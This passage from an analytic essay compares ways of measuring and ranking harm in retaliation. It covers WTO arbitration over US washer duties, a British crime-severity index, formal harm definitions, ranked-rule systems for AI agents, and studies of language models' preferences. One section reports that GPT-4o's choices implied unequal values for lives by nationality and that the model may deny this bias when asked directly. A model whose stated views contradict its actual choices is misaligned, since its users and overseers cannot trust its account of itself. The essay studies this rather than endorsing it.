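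After Korea won its case and the United States failed to comply in time, Korea asked to retaliate by $711 million a year. According to Third World Network, a development advocacy group, Korea also asked for a formula to cover any future harm to its other exports. The United States objected in January 2018, and USTR argued in its filing that the harm was zero. The arbitrator set the amount for washers at $74.40 million a year, about a tenth of Korea's figure.

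To reach that amount, the arbitrator had to decide what the United States would have done if it had obeyed the rules. Korea assumed there would have been no duties. The United States argued it would have changed the duties instead of ending them. The arbitrator largely accepted the US view and used duties the Commerce Department had already calculated without zeroing. Under that calculation, Samsung's duty would have fallen from 9.29% to zero and LG's from 13.02% to a figure the arbitrator kept confidential.

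The next problem was to estimate how many washers Korean companies would have sold under those lower duties. Korea took its companies' market share from before the duties, adjusted it for prices, and applied it to the size of the US market in 2017. This treated every later change in Korean sales as an effect of the duties. The United States started from actual sales in 2017. But the unlawful duties had already reduced those sales, so the more damage the duties had done, the smaller the estimated harm would be.

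The United States used an Armington model, which treats washers from different countries as similar but not identical products. If a duty makes Korean washers more expensive, some buyers switch to American or other foreign ones, and the model estimates how many. The arbitrator adopted this kind of model but ran it in two steps:

1. It estimated how the unlawful duties would have changed each supplier's share of the market as it was before the duties, and applied the new shares to the total US market in 2017.
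2. It replaced the unlawful duties with the lower ones and estimated Korean sales again.

The difference between the two estimates of Korean sales was the harm. Korea's actual sales in 2017 played no part in the calculation.

A hypothetical example shows how much the results of these methods can differ. Suppose Korean companies had 20% of the US market before the duties. The model predicts a share of 16% under the unlawful duties and 17.5% under the lower ones. By 2017 the market is worth $6 billion, but actual Korean sales have fallen to $100 million, partly for reasons unrelated to the duties.

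| Method | Sales with the unlawful duties | Sales if the US had complied | Annual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the old share and assume no duties | $100 million (actual) | $1,200 million | $1,100 million |
| Arbitrator's two steps | $960 million (estimated) | $1,050 million | $90 million |
| Start from actual sales and assume lower duties | $100 million (actual) | $109 million | $9 million |

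The last row assumes that the lower duties would raise actual sales by the same 9.4% as in the arbitrator's method. All three methods measure harm in dollars, yet the highest result is more than 100 times the lowest. So parties who agree to measure harm in money can still disagree about what would have happened without the wrong, as a firm and its supplier might disagree about how many orders were lost because of a leak.

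The arbitrator's choice of lower duties is also open to criticism. WTO rules call for retaliation equivalent to the harm, but arbitrators measure the harm against a reasonable alternative, which doesn't have to be the most likely one. No panel had examined whether the recalculated duties would be lawful, and nobody can appeal an arbitrator's decision. An arbitrator could avoid these problems by always assuming that the unlawful measure never existed, but this would exaggerate the harm if a small change would have been enough to comply. The United States never adopted the recalculated duties, and it ended the duties altogether after LG and Samsung decided to build washer factories there.

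The gap between the two sides' figures probably overstates the real uncertainty. The injured country has a reason to ask for a lot, because an arbitrator can't award more than it requests, and the other side has a reason to admit to very little. The gap between the request and the award was smaller in a more recent dispute, over US duties on Spanish olives. The European Union proposed retaliation of $35 million a year (Fortune, 2024). The United States again argued that the other side had used the wrong counterfactual (USTR, *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America*, 2025). In October 2025 the arbitrator allowed $13.64 million a year (Kanth, *EU gains right to retaliate to tune of $13.64 million annually*, 2025).

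Equivalence also limits deterrence. Retaliation covers only losses after the deadline for compliance, so a country that breaks the rules for years but complies by then faces none. Bedford describes trade retaliation as mainly a way to press countries to comply, but a country that values its unlawful tariff more than the trade it would lose can keep the tariff and accept the retaliation.

### The WTO system in 2026

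The method works only if a dispute reaches an arbitrator, and since 2019 a losing country has easily been able to prevent this by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body. The body has too few members to hear cases, so the ruling against the country never takes effect. By September 2026 countries had made 25 such "appeals into the void," four of them in the previous year, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).

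In November 2026, 132 WTO members proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies on the Appellate Body, as the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports. The United States refused again, arguing that the body had created rights and obligations that members never agreed to. Other countries have set up a substitute that hears appeals by arbitration. It has 61 members and has resolved two appeals, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*.

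At the same November meeting, Brazil challenged US duties of 25% and 12.5% on its goods. The United States had imposed them after its own investigations, saying they addressed Brazilian policies that harm it. It blocked Brazil's first request for a panel. The country that claims an injury has therefore judged both the injury and the response, which the WTO's rules were supposed to prevent.

### Measuring crimes by their sentences

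Criminal sentences are another possible measure of harm, because each one assigns an amount of punishment to a crime. *Mixed signals for police improvement* (Higgins, 2017) describes an index that Britain's Office for National Statistics developed to track the seriousness of recorded crime. Statisticians averaged the penalties that courts in England and Wales had imposed over five years for each of more than 200 kinds of offense. They converted fines and other penalties into equivalent days in prison. The weights ran from 3 for possessing cannabis to 7,979 for homicide.

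Police can use the weights to compare places. Suppose one town records a burglary (438), two assaults (127 each), a stolen car (34) and a threat to kill (280), for a total of 1,006. Another records a robbery (746), an arson (439), a pickpocketing (86) and two cases of shoplifting (13 each), for a total of 1,297. Both towns recorded five crimes, but the second town's are more serious by this measure.

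The index ranks every offense and gives exact differences in seriousness, but these differences depend on which penalties the statisticians use. Robbery is 1.7 times as serious as burglary when measured by actual sentences, but 18 times as serious in the Cambridge Harm Index, which uses the starting points in official sentencing guidelines. Neither source is clearly better. Average sentences can exaggerate the seriousness of offenses such as fraud if prosecutors pursue only the worst cases, and Higgins finds the 18-fold gap hard to believe.

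Adding up the weights is as doubtful as adding up survey ratings. About 2,660 cases of cannabis possession have the same total as one homicide, though few people would consider them equally bad. The total may still help a police force plan its work, since it combines the number of crimes with how severely courts treat them. Higgins warns that if managers judge officers by the score, officers may be tempted to record serious crimes as minor ones.

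Using such an index to decide whether sentences are proportionate would be circular, because its weights come from the sentences themselves. If burglars are sentenced to an average of 438 days in prison, burglary has a weight of 438, and the average sentence seems proportionate. If courts doubled every burglary sentence, the weight would eventually rise to 876, and the new average would seem just as proportionate.

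A judge could still use the index to spot an unusual sentence. If most burglars get about 438 days and one gets 2,000 for a similar offense, the gap suggests a breach of von Hirsch's ordinal proportionality. But testing the whole scale would require evidence about harm that doesn't come from sentences, such as victims' losses or injuries.

The index is even less useful to a private retaliator, because it covers only crimes. A firm that withholds money from its supplier or publishes a truthful warning may commit no crime, in which case the index would give these responses no weight, however much they hurt the supplier.

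### Ranking by one agreed dimension

These legal systems set exact limits on retaliation only when they consider few factors. WTO arbitrators can name an amount because they count lost trade and ignore how deliberate the breach was. The Air Services tribunal considered questions of principle as well as losses, and could reach only an approximate judgment.

Suppose the firm and its supplier had agreed in their contract to compare a wrong and a response only by the money each costs the other side, using the middle of the range when a cost is uncertain. The complaint would then count as $4,000, the withheld payment as $10,000, the warning as $17,500 and the retaliatory leak as $40,000. This gives a complete ranking and settles the hard comparison between the warning and the withheld payment.

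But the original leak also cost $40,000, so a rule of equivalence would allow the firm to leak the supplier's files and expose 50 customers who had done nothing wrong. Similarly, when a country raises tariffs in response to a trade breach, its own consumers may pay more, and exporters who had no part in the breach lose sales. A cap based on the injured country's lost trade doesn't separately count either harm. Article 51, by contrast, allows a tribunal to consider the effects on other states.

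The contract could instead forbid any response that exposes customers and use money to rank the rest. This would resemble the Danube case, in which the kind of right Czechoslovakia violated mattered more than the amount of damage. The firm and its supplier would still have to agree on which harms to forbid, and measuring harm only in money can't help them decide.

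## How an AI system could pick the least bad response

A contract that ranks responses only by money doesn't cover exposed customers or acts that nobody can undo. If a firm lets an AI system choose its response, the system's designers have to decide in advance how to handle these. Computer scientists have mostly tried either measuring harm as a number or ranking rules by importance and having the system break the least important ones.

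### Measuring harm against what would have happened

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) begins by comparing two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients recover, but doctors prefer treatment 1 because nobody who dies after receiving it would have lived without it.

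Their measure captures this difference by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a default action, such as giving no treatment:

h = Σ P(y*) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

Here y is the actual outcome, and y* is an outcome the default action might have produced. P(y*) is the probability that it would have produced y*, given what actually happened, and U is how well off the person is. Taking the maximum with zero stops benefits in some cases from canceling harms in others. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, treatment 1's expected harm is 0. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have survived untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1.

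A system can then maximize U − λh, where λ is a number the designers choose to set how averse the system is to causing harm. Any positive λ makes it prefer treatment 1. Richens and colleagues also tried this on a statistical model of the drug aripiprazole. A dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and lost only 2% of the benefit. If retaliation works the same way, a slightly milder response would lose very little deterrence, but a firm would need evidence about how suppliers react to know whether this is true.

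The measure depends on a causal model, which describes how each possible act would change the outcome. Records of outcomes aren't enough, since the two treatments look identical when judged by recovery rates alone. More generally, Richens and colleagues consider systems whose objectives depend only on circumstances, acts and outcomes. They prove that, under fairly weak conditions, some change in such a system's environment will lead it to choose needlessly harmful acts, even if it retrains after the change. So a system acting for the firm would have to estimate what the supplier would have done, and how it would have fared, if the firm had responded differently.

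### Choosing the baseline

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. If an act causes outcome o and an alternative would have led to o′, the harm relative to that alternative is

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

where u is the person's utility and d is the default. The total harm is the largest value across all the alternatives. For example, suppose the customary tip on a meal is $20, but a diner has only $5 in cash and the restaurant doesn't take tips by card. If each dollar is one unit of utility, leaving $1 harms the waiter by min(20, 5) − 1, or 4. Leaving the whole $5 does no harm, because the diner couldn't have left more.

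Under this measure, with recovery as the default, treatment 2 harms the 20% of patients it kills. Treatment 1 harms 16%, because 20% die after receiving it and treatment 2 would have saved four fifths of them. Beckers and colleagues object to using "no treatment" as the default because a doctor who treated nobody would then harm nobody, which would make treating nobody look better than treatment 2.

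The same objection applies to retaliation, where doing nothing is the obvious default. Suppose the supplier will leak again and expose 20 more customers if no one responds, and a complaint would prevent this. If doing nothing is the default action, it causes no harm. But if the default is that each customer's information stays private, and privacy is worth 1 and exposure 0, doing nothing harms 20 people by 1 each.

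Richens and colleagues can avoid this result by choosing another default action. In their example, Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs. This harms him if she works in a golf shop and he has already paid for them, but not if he was only hoping for a present. A firm that promised to protect its customers' data is more like the shop clerk, so its default might be to take some protective action. The designers therefore have to decide what the firm owes its customers before the system can measure harm to them.

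They also have to choose a default for the wrongdoer. The table uses the midpoint of each response's cost range, excludes the customers and treats each dollar as one unit of utility.

| Response | Cost to the supplier | Harm if the default is the supplier's current position | Harm if the default is having paid $40,000 in compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complain to an arbitrator | $4,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
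| Withhold money the firm owes | $10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Publish a truthful warning | $17,500 | 17,500 | 0 |
| Leak the supplier's files | $40,000 | 40,000 | 0 |

To rank the responses, it is better to measure the harm first and decide separately how much of it the supplier has to put up with. The second default includes a judgment about what the supplier deserves in the measure of harm. The firm might consider this fairer, because the supplier caused a $40,000 loss and ought to make up for it, but all four responses then score zero, so the system can't identify the least bad one.

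In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern accept that people will disagree about defaults and consider this a feature of their definition. People who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending his life, for instance, may be starting from different defaults. The same idea helps explain a dispute between a firm and its supplier, but a system acting for the firm still has to choose one default.

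Richens and colleagues have a further objection to the rival measure. In one example, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and another shoots him because the officer doesn't, so the soldier dies either way. But the definition of causation behind the measure lets us imagine a rescue attempt while holding fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter didn't fire. In that imagined case the soldier lives, so the officer's decision counts as harming him. A system using this measure might similarly blame the firm for not complaining, even if a complaint would only have led someone else to leak the files.

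### Adding up harm to different people

A response can affect the supplier, its employees and both companies' customers, so a system that measures harm also has to combine the harms to different people. The simplest method is to add them up. This assumes that a unit of harm is equally bad whoever suffers it, which is the kind of comparison between people that Arrow refused to make.

Adding up harms also ignores how they are distributed. Beckers and colleagues suggest a fixed penalty whenever the average harm to some identifiable group is much higher than the average for everyone. The designers must list the protected groups in advance, and the list could include every group of five people or fewer. Such a penalty would count against killing one healthy passer-by to give his organs to five patients.

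But retaliation concentrates harm on purpose. If every small group has this protection, so does the supplier's owner, and any response that hurts the owner badly enough will incur the penalty. The designers would need to exempt wrongdoers while still protecting the 50 customers whose information a retaliatory leak would expose. They could also make the penalty so large that any response that spares the protected groups ranks above any response that doesn't, in which case the numerical measure would work much like a rule that outranks all others.

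### Ranking rules by importance

Designers who don't trust numerical measures of harm can instead list ethical principles and say which are worse to violate. They might, for example, rank killing as worse than stealing and stealing as worse than lying. If every available plan violates some principle, the system chooses the least unethical plan. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) developed this method in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* and applied it to an uncrewed aircraft.

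*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) tests the program with model checking, a technique that examines every way a model of a system can behave. The paper proves that the program never carries out a plan it knows to be unethical if it has an ethical one, and that otherwise it carries out the least unethical plan available.

*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) formally defines an ethical policy as a finite set of principles that are all ranked against one another, with ties allowed. An act either violates a principle or doesn't, so exposing one customer violates "expose no customers" just as much as exposing 50 does. To distinguish these acts, designers have to add and rank more principles, such as "expose no more than 20 customers."

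A proof of this kind shows that the system follows its rules, but the rules may still be bad. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home meant to evacuate people during a fire at night. The home followed the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as a means to a good one. Its programmers gave people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. People could only find their way out with the lights on, so the home would have had to use a bad effect to achieve a good one, and it didn't evacuate them. The programmers had not foreseen this, and Dennis and Fisher doubt that many people reading the rules would have noticed it.

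*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a more flexible system for self-driving cars. Each rule has a score for how badly an outcome violates it. The score for a speed rule might be how long the car stays over the limit, and the score for a collision rule might be the energy of the car's impact on human bodies. Some rules take priority over others, but designers don't have to rank every pair. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates a higher-priority rule less.

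A rulebook can leave hard comparisons open. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle by squeezing past within its lane or by crossing the lane marking to leave more room. If neither the lane rule nor the room rule takes priority, the rulebook ranks neither path above the other. Designers can accept either path, or they can add a priority between the two rules, which decides between the paths without changing any strict ranking the rulebook already gives. The firm could do the same with its own rules about cost and reversibility.

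### How a minor breach can outweigh a disaster

When a rulebook ranks its rules in a strict order, a lower rule matters only if the options tie on every higher one. Suppose the firm's first rule is to expose as few customers as possible and its second is to limit the supplier's losses. One response would reveal a single customer's email address and cost the supplier $100. Another would reveal nothing and cost the supplier $5 million, forcing it to close. The system would choose the second response, even if the loss were a thousand times larger.

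Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, turn this kind of order into weights. MoralityGym is a set of 98 simulated dilemmas, mostly inspired by the trolley problem, for testing AI agents. Each agent gets a score between 0 and 1 for how well it follows each norm, and the overall score is a weighted average. The lowest norm has a weight of 1. Each higher norm has the weight

w = (sum of all lower weights + 1) / β

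where β is the smallest difference in compliance that the designers consider significant. If β is 0.01, the weights of four norms, from lowest to highest, are 1, 200, 20,200 and 2,040,200.

In one dilemma, the top norm forbids harming someone by pushing them and has a weight of 200, while the lower norm is to minimize deaths and has a weight of 1. An agent that lets all five people on the track die loses 1 point before averaging. A policy that would save all five but had a 1% chance of pushing a bystander to his death would lose about 2 points, so the agent would score higher by letting the five people die.

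If the chance of pushing the bystander were 0.1%, the loss would be about 0.2 points and saving the five would score higher. The preferred option changes at about 0.5%, a threshold set by the choice of β. So designers who rank norms to avoid putting numbers on them may end up choosing a less noticeable exchange rate anyway. But unlike a strict order, the weights allow a very small risk to be outweighed.

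The results also show how much the top norms dominate the score. In a dilemma where an agent could sacrifice itself, an agent that moved at random scored 0.955 out of 1, higher than three of the four trained agents, plausibly because random moves seldom produce the acts that the highest norms forbid. Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that a strict order can't represent dilemmas between norms of equal force.

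Researchers are still developing systems of ranked rules. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes priorities that designers can adjust, with an explanation of how the system resolved each conflict. If the system closed down a supplier to protect one email address, the firm's owner could at least see why and change the order of the priorities.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgment. It gives no numerical weights to the factors it lists for weighing a possible harm, which include how likely, severe and reversible the harm would be, how many people it would affect, whether they consented to the risk, and how directly Claude would contribute to it. A short list of prohibitions applies whatever the benefits, but most choices depend on weighing everything together. The factors cover most of what matters in the supplier case, but they don't determine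 how many dollars of harm to the supplier are worth accepting to avoid an irreversible act.

### Combining several rankings

A system might also have several plausible rankings and no way to tell which is right. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) think that how people should act when unsure which moral theory is correct depends on how much information the theories provide. If the theories give options comparable scores, an agent can multiply each theory's score for an option by the probability that the theory is right, add the results, and choose the option with the highest total. If the theories only rank options, an agent can treat the rankings as votes, and MacAskill favors combining them with a voting rule called the Borda count.

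Under the Borda count, an option gets one point in each ranking for every option below it. The system multiplies those points by its confidence in the ranking, then adds up each option's points across all the rankings. Suppose the firm can't complain and has to choose between publishing the warning and withholding $10,000. The system is 60% confident in a ranking that puts the warning first because it breaks no promise, and 40% confident in one that puts withholding first because it is easier to reverse. The warning gets 0.6 points and withholding gets 0.4, so the system publishes the warning.

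Now suppose someone points out that the firm could also withhold $9,800, which both rankings consider slightly milder than withholding $10,000.

| Response | Points from the first ranking (60%) | Points from the second ranking (40%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the warning | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Withhold $9,800 | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Withhold $10,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

The system now withholds $9,800, although nobody has learned anything new about how bad the warning is. Splitting one option into two similar ones gave withholding more chances to score points. A designer could count near-duplicates as a single option, but would then have to decide how similar two responses must be to qualify.

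The Borda count also treats every step in a ranking as equally large, so the $200 difference between the two amounts counts as much as the difference between withholding money and publishing a warning. It needs complete rankings too, which a theory may not provide if it treats some values as incomparable. The Borda count is therefore most useful when a system has several clear rankings that conflict.

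### Working through the supplier's case

In the original example, the system can reach a decision with very little measurement. Suppose the firm's aim is to stop further leaks, and any of its responses except doing nothing would achieve this equally well. The system could then take four steps:

1. Remove any response that can't achieve the aim. Doing nothing wouldn't stop another leak.
2. Remove any response that is worse than the original wrong in some respect. Leaking the supplier's files would expose 50 people, compared with 20 in the original leak.
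3. Remove any response that another one dominates. This rules out withholding the payment, which the complaint dominates.
4. Use a stated preference to choose among the rest. If the firm prefers reversible acts, the system files the complaint.

The second step avoids weighing money against privacy, but it can be too strict. It would reject a response that cost the supplier $40,001 and exposed nobody, although almost anyone would consider that less bad than the original leak. A firm could allow such exceptions when every reasonable way of weighing the harms agrees that the response is less bad. In this case it doesn't need to, because it has milder responses that work.

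The complaint could cost as much as $8,000 and the warning as little as $5,000, so dominance can't rank them and the fourth step is needed. In a rulebook, the firm would express its preference by giving the reversibility rule priority over the cost rule.

This preference is unlikely to cost the supplier much. If every amount in each range were equally likely and the two costs were independent, the warning would be cheaper only about 2% of the time, and by no more than $3,000. But as a strict rule, the preference would make the system choose a reversible act that cost the supplier $1 million over a permanent one that cost $5. It is safer to use the preference only when the remaining responses have similar costs.

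### When the milder response is less likely to work

These steps work only if the responses are equally effective. Suppose the complaint had a 50% chance of preventing another leak and the warning had a 90% chance. The complaint would still be milder, but it would be five times as likely to leave the firm and its customers unprotected.

Let L be the badness of another leak, measured on the same scale as the supplier's losses. At the middle of each cost range, the expected badness is 4,000 + 0.5L for the complaint and 17,500 + 0.1L for the warning. The two are equal when L is 33,750, and the warning is the better choice if L is higher.

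The result also changes with the weight the system gives to reversibility, to harm the firm itself causes, and to harm that falls on a wrongdoer.

| Assumption | Complaint | Warning | Less bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another leak is as bad as a $40,000 loss | 24,000 | 21,500 | Warning |
| The same, but being hard to reverse adds 5,000 to the warning | 24,000 | 26,500 | Complaint |
| The same as the first row, but harm the firm does counts 1.5 times | 26,000 | 30,250 | Complaint |
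| The same as the first row, but harm to the supplier counts half | 22,000 | 12,750 | Warning |
| Another leak is as bad as a $100,000 loss | 54,000 | 27,500 | Warning |

In every row, another leak is worse than the warning, and the warning is worse than the complaint. A system with only this ranking couldn't choose between them, so it also needs a rough estimate of how much worse each is than the next. The third row uses Richens and colleagues' approach with λ at 0.5, and even that moderate aversion to causing harm reverses the first row's result.

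The numbers can be rough. Suppose the firm's owner is sure that another leak would be at least as bad as losing $80,000, and that the difficulty of reversing the warning adds no more than $10,000 to its badness. Choosing the warning reduces the expected badness of another leak by at least 0.4 × $80,000, or $32,000. It adds at most $23,500 in other harm, so the system can choose the warning without more exact figures.

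### Gathering facts, asking a person or holding back

When the result is close, the system can first check whether any missing fact would change it. In the first row of the table, the warning is better only if it costs the supplier less than $20,000. Its possible cost runs from $5,000 to $30,000, so the system has reason to find out how many of the supplier's clients would leave. Knowing how often suppliers obey this arbitrator would also help. But if the warning were better even at its highest possible cost, further research would only delay the response.

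The firm could also gather information by trying the milder response first, publishing the warning only if the complaint fails. Since the complaint fails half the time, the average cost to the supplier is $4,000 + 0.5 × $17,500, or $12,750, which is less than the warning's $17,500. If the two responses fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. Even if every supplier that ignores a warning also ignores a complaint, the chance is 10%, the same as for the warning alone.

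This plan is better than publishing the warning immediately if the firm can learn that the complaint has failed in time to act before the supplier leaks again. If the responses fail independently and the risk of a leak during the wait is below about 5%, the plan leaves a smaller chance of another leak than publishing immediately does. A system that looks only for the best single response would miss this plan.

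Research cannot settle how much worse an act is for being hard to reverse, which is a good reason to refer the choice to a person. The owner may not know the right weight any better than the system does, but has the authority to set the firm's priorities and has to answer for the result. The system can make the question easier by working out the weight at which the decision changes. In the first row, it could ask whether the warning's permanence should count for more than $2,500. By recording the answer, it can also avoid the circular choices that people make when they weigh the same harms differently from one day to the next.

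An AI system can refer a decision to a human only if there is time. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern describe a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead. It could alert its driver, who would have ten seconds to react, but it will crash in eight. The car steers into a safety fence, injuring the driver much less severely than if it had done nothing. A designer has to decide in advance what such a car should do. Censi and colleagues don't let a rulebook forbid any outcome absolutely, because sometimes every outcome is terrible and the car still has to pick one.

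Retaliation rarely has to happen within seconds. Anthropic's constitution advises Claude to be especially careful with potentially destructive actions when it works with little supervision, because pausing for human confirmation is usually most worthwhile just before such an action. A public warning calls for this kind of pause because the firm can't make readers forget it. The firm can withdraw a complaint, so filing one needs less scrutiny, and the system could do so while it waits for the owner to decide about the warning.

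Sometimes the system should not retaliate at all. If no response can achieve the aim, harming the supplier accomplishes nothing. If every effective response is clearly worse than the original wrong, the firm should accept its loss or look for a remedy that isn't retaliation. The system should also not retaliate when it isn't confident that the supplier was responsible, because comparing responses precisely doesn't help if the firm harms the wrong company.

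Being unable to rank two responses is a weak reason to do nothing. If the complaint and the warning are both clearly less bad than letting the supplier leak again, either would be better than waiting indefinitely for a way to compare them. The system can wait for the owner's answer if another leak is unlikely in the meantime, and the firm can make a leak less likely by cutting off the supplier's access to its files.

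## How consistently language models rank harms and choose responses

The systems described so far follow rules written by their designers. A firm could instead describe its dispute to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write answers, and ask it what to do. Nobody decides in advance how the model weighs a supplier's financial loss against a customer's loss of privacy, so researchers have to infer this from its answers. Those answers may not fit any stable ranking of harms. Even if they do, the model may still recommend a response that is among the worst by that ranking.

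### Turning repeated choices into a scale

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of short descriptions and had them choose the outcome they preferred. They drew the pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, including receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid devastating the Earth. Few of the outcomes related to retaliation. Models often answer the same question differently when asked again, so the researchers generally asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the two options.

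They then fitted the answers to a formula that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that the value a model gives an outcome varies randomly around an average, following a bell curve. The probability that the model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here μ is an outcome's average value, σ is how widely its value varies, and Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 98%. If the square root is 1 for every pair, an outcome that the model picks 84% of the time is one unit better than the alternative, and one that it picks 98% of the time is two units better.

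The distances between outcomes therefore come from the model's inconsistency. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that preferences alone determine only the order of the outcomes. If a model always picked the better of two guaranteed outcomes, those choices would not show how much better it was.

The order fits the answers of large models well. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, in which the model picks x over y, y over z and z over x. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, and with outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted rankings predicted 94% of the choices the researchers had held back, and at least 89% for every model and topic.

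High accuracy is easier to reach on a list whose items differ as widely as a kayak and an asteroid. As with the simulated juries, a model could get all the easy pairs right and still be unreliable on the close ones.

### How much the distances depend on the noise

Another common formula, the Bradley–Terry model, replaces the bell curve with a slightly different logistic curve. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026), a study of hospital management, uses it to infer how a model weighs two outcomes against each other. The choice of curve hardly affects the order of responses but can change the gaps between them. Suppose a model judges response A milder than B 84% of the time, and milder than C 99.9% of the time. The gap between A and C is 3.1 times the gap between A and B using the bell curve with equal spreads, and 4.2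 times using the logistic curve.

Twenty answers per pair aren't enough to tell which is right. A model that picks one option 98% of the time has about a two in three chance of picking it all 20 times, so its answers would often look the same as those of a model that picks it 99.9% of the time.

A more basic problem is that a model may answer consistently because a comparison is easy, not because much is at stake. Almost any model should say every time that withholding $9,800 is milder than withholding $10,000, although the difference is trivial. When comparing either sum with publishing a warning, the same model might call each option milder half the time. Thurstone's formula can fit all these answers by giving the warning a wide spread and the two sums narrow ones. But it would still assign the warning an average badness, even if Raz or Chang is right that no single number represents how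 the warning compares with the sums.

As a separate check, Mazeika and colleagues asked models about gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They compared each gamble's fitted value with the probability-weighted average value of its outcomes. The two were closer in more capable models. This is better evidence for the distances on the scale than the fit itself, because stretching some parts of the scale would usually break the match.

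In contrast, *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports inconsistency in a test with prices. It compares a model's answers about two offers with the compensation the model names directly for the difference between them. If the answers put one offer at $300 and the other at $220, the compensation should be $80. A firm that asked a model how much worse the warning was than the withheld payment might similarly get a figure that conflicted with the model's separate ratings of each.

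Exchange rates depend less on the noise assumption, since they require only the point at which a model treats two options as equal. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the values of different numbers of lives in different countries,

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

where N is the number of lives and a and b are constants for each country. They then looked for the numbers at which two countries' curves gave the same value. GPT-4o traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They add that the model may deny favoring any country if someone asks it outright. Its choices fit a scale well enough to reveal this rate, but few people would accept the rate as correct. If the same rate affected the model's advice, its ranking of two retaliations could depend on the nationality of the people they hurt.

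### Wording and the order of the options

When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever option came first. With $10,000 it always picked the money, and with $1,000 it always picked the car. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models express indifference by always picking A or always picking B. Counting such answers as an even split made the fitted values predict the model's other choices much better, which supports their reading.

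Picking whichever option came first doesn't show that the model ranked the car and the $3,000 equally. Raz's test is to raise the sum slightly, say to $3,100. If the model still picked whichever option came first, the two options would not have been equal, and the result would look more like parity, incomparability or vagueness. The other two sums in the example are too far from $3,000 to test this.

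Asking the question only once hides the problem, because the answer "A" looks like a definite preference. A firm comparing two responses should therefore ask in both orders. If the model picks a different response when the order changes, it can't rank them, and the firm can refer the decision to its owner.

Other changes to the questions had less effect. Mazeika and colleagues translated them into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, relabeled the options and put the questions after long software logs. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the fitted values stayed highly correlated across these versions. But such correlations mostly reflect the outcomes whose values are far apart.

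*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that the models' choices still formed cycles when the prompt and the order of the options were held fixed. As the title suggests, several rankings predict the choices better than one does, which challenges the assumption that the remaining inconsistency is random noise around one ranking.

Switching between criteria would undermine the fitted distances between responses. Suppose a model ranks responses by cost in 70% of its answers and by reversibility in the rest. It will rank a warning that costs the supplier $6,000 as milder than withholding $10,000 in 70% of its answers. The split will be the same if the firm withholds $10 million, so the fitted distance won't change even though the amount withheld is a thousand times larger.

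### What models call right, predict and choose

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separates a model's moral judgment from its choice. In each scenario, someone sees a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative commit an assault, a burglary or a fraud. Each crime has four levels of severity, which for assault run from a shove in a hallway to a beating that causes fractures. With variations in wording, this produced 1,296 prompts, and the researchers gave each one to six models three times.

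| Question | What it asks for | Share of answers in favor of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Is it right to report it? | A moral judgment | Over 90% on average |
| Do people report it? | A prediction | About 50% |
| Do you report it? | The model's own decision | Over 90% on average |

For all three questions, models favored reporting more often when the crime was worse and less often when the culprit was closer to the witness. But closeness affected the predictions far more than the judgments or decisions. For example, when the witness's best friend committed a burglary, o3-mini answered that reporting it was right but that people would not do it.

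The predictions and decisions are compatible, although the paper calls the gap between them an inconsistency. A person can believe that people ought to report their relatives but usually don't. The gap still affects advice. A firm that asks a model what companies usually do about a leak may get a different recommendation from one that asks, on the same facts, what it ought to do.

Because reporting rates are high, the decisions also reveal little about how models rank crimes. A model that would report both the shove and the beating may still rate the beating as worse. Its predictions about people are more informative because they can vary more with severity.

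The evidence that those predictions are accurate is limited. Four people answered the same question for 80 of the scenarios, and all four agreed on 61% of them. The models' predictions differed from their answers by about 23 percentage points on average. The paper describes these people as hired annotators in one place and as members of the research team in another. Reporting a crime is only loosely similar to retaliation, and the models could choose only whether to report, not how harshly to respond.

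### Scoring escalation

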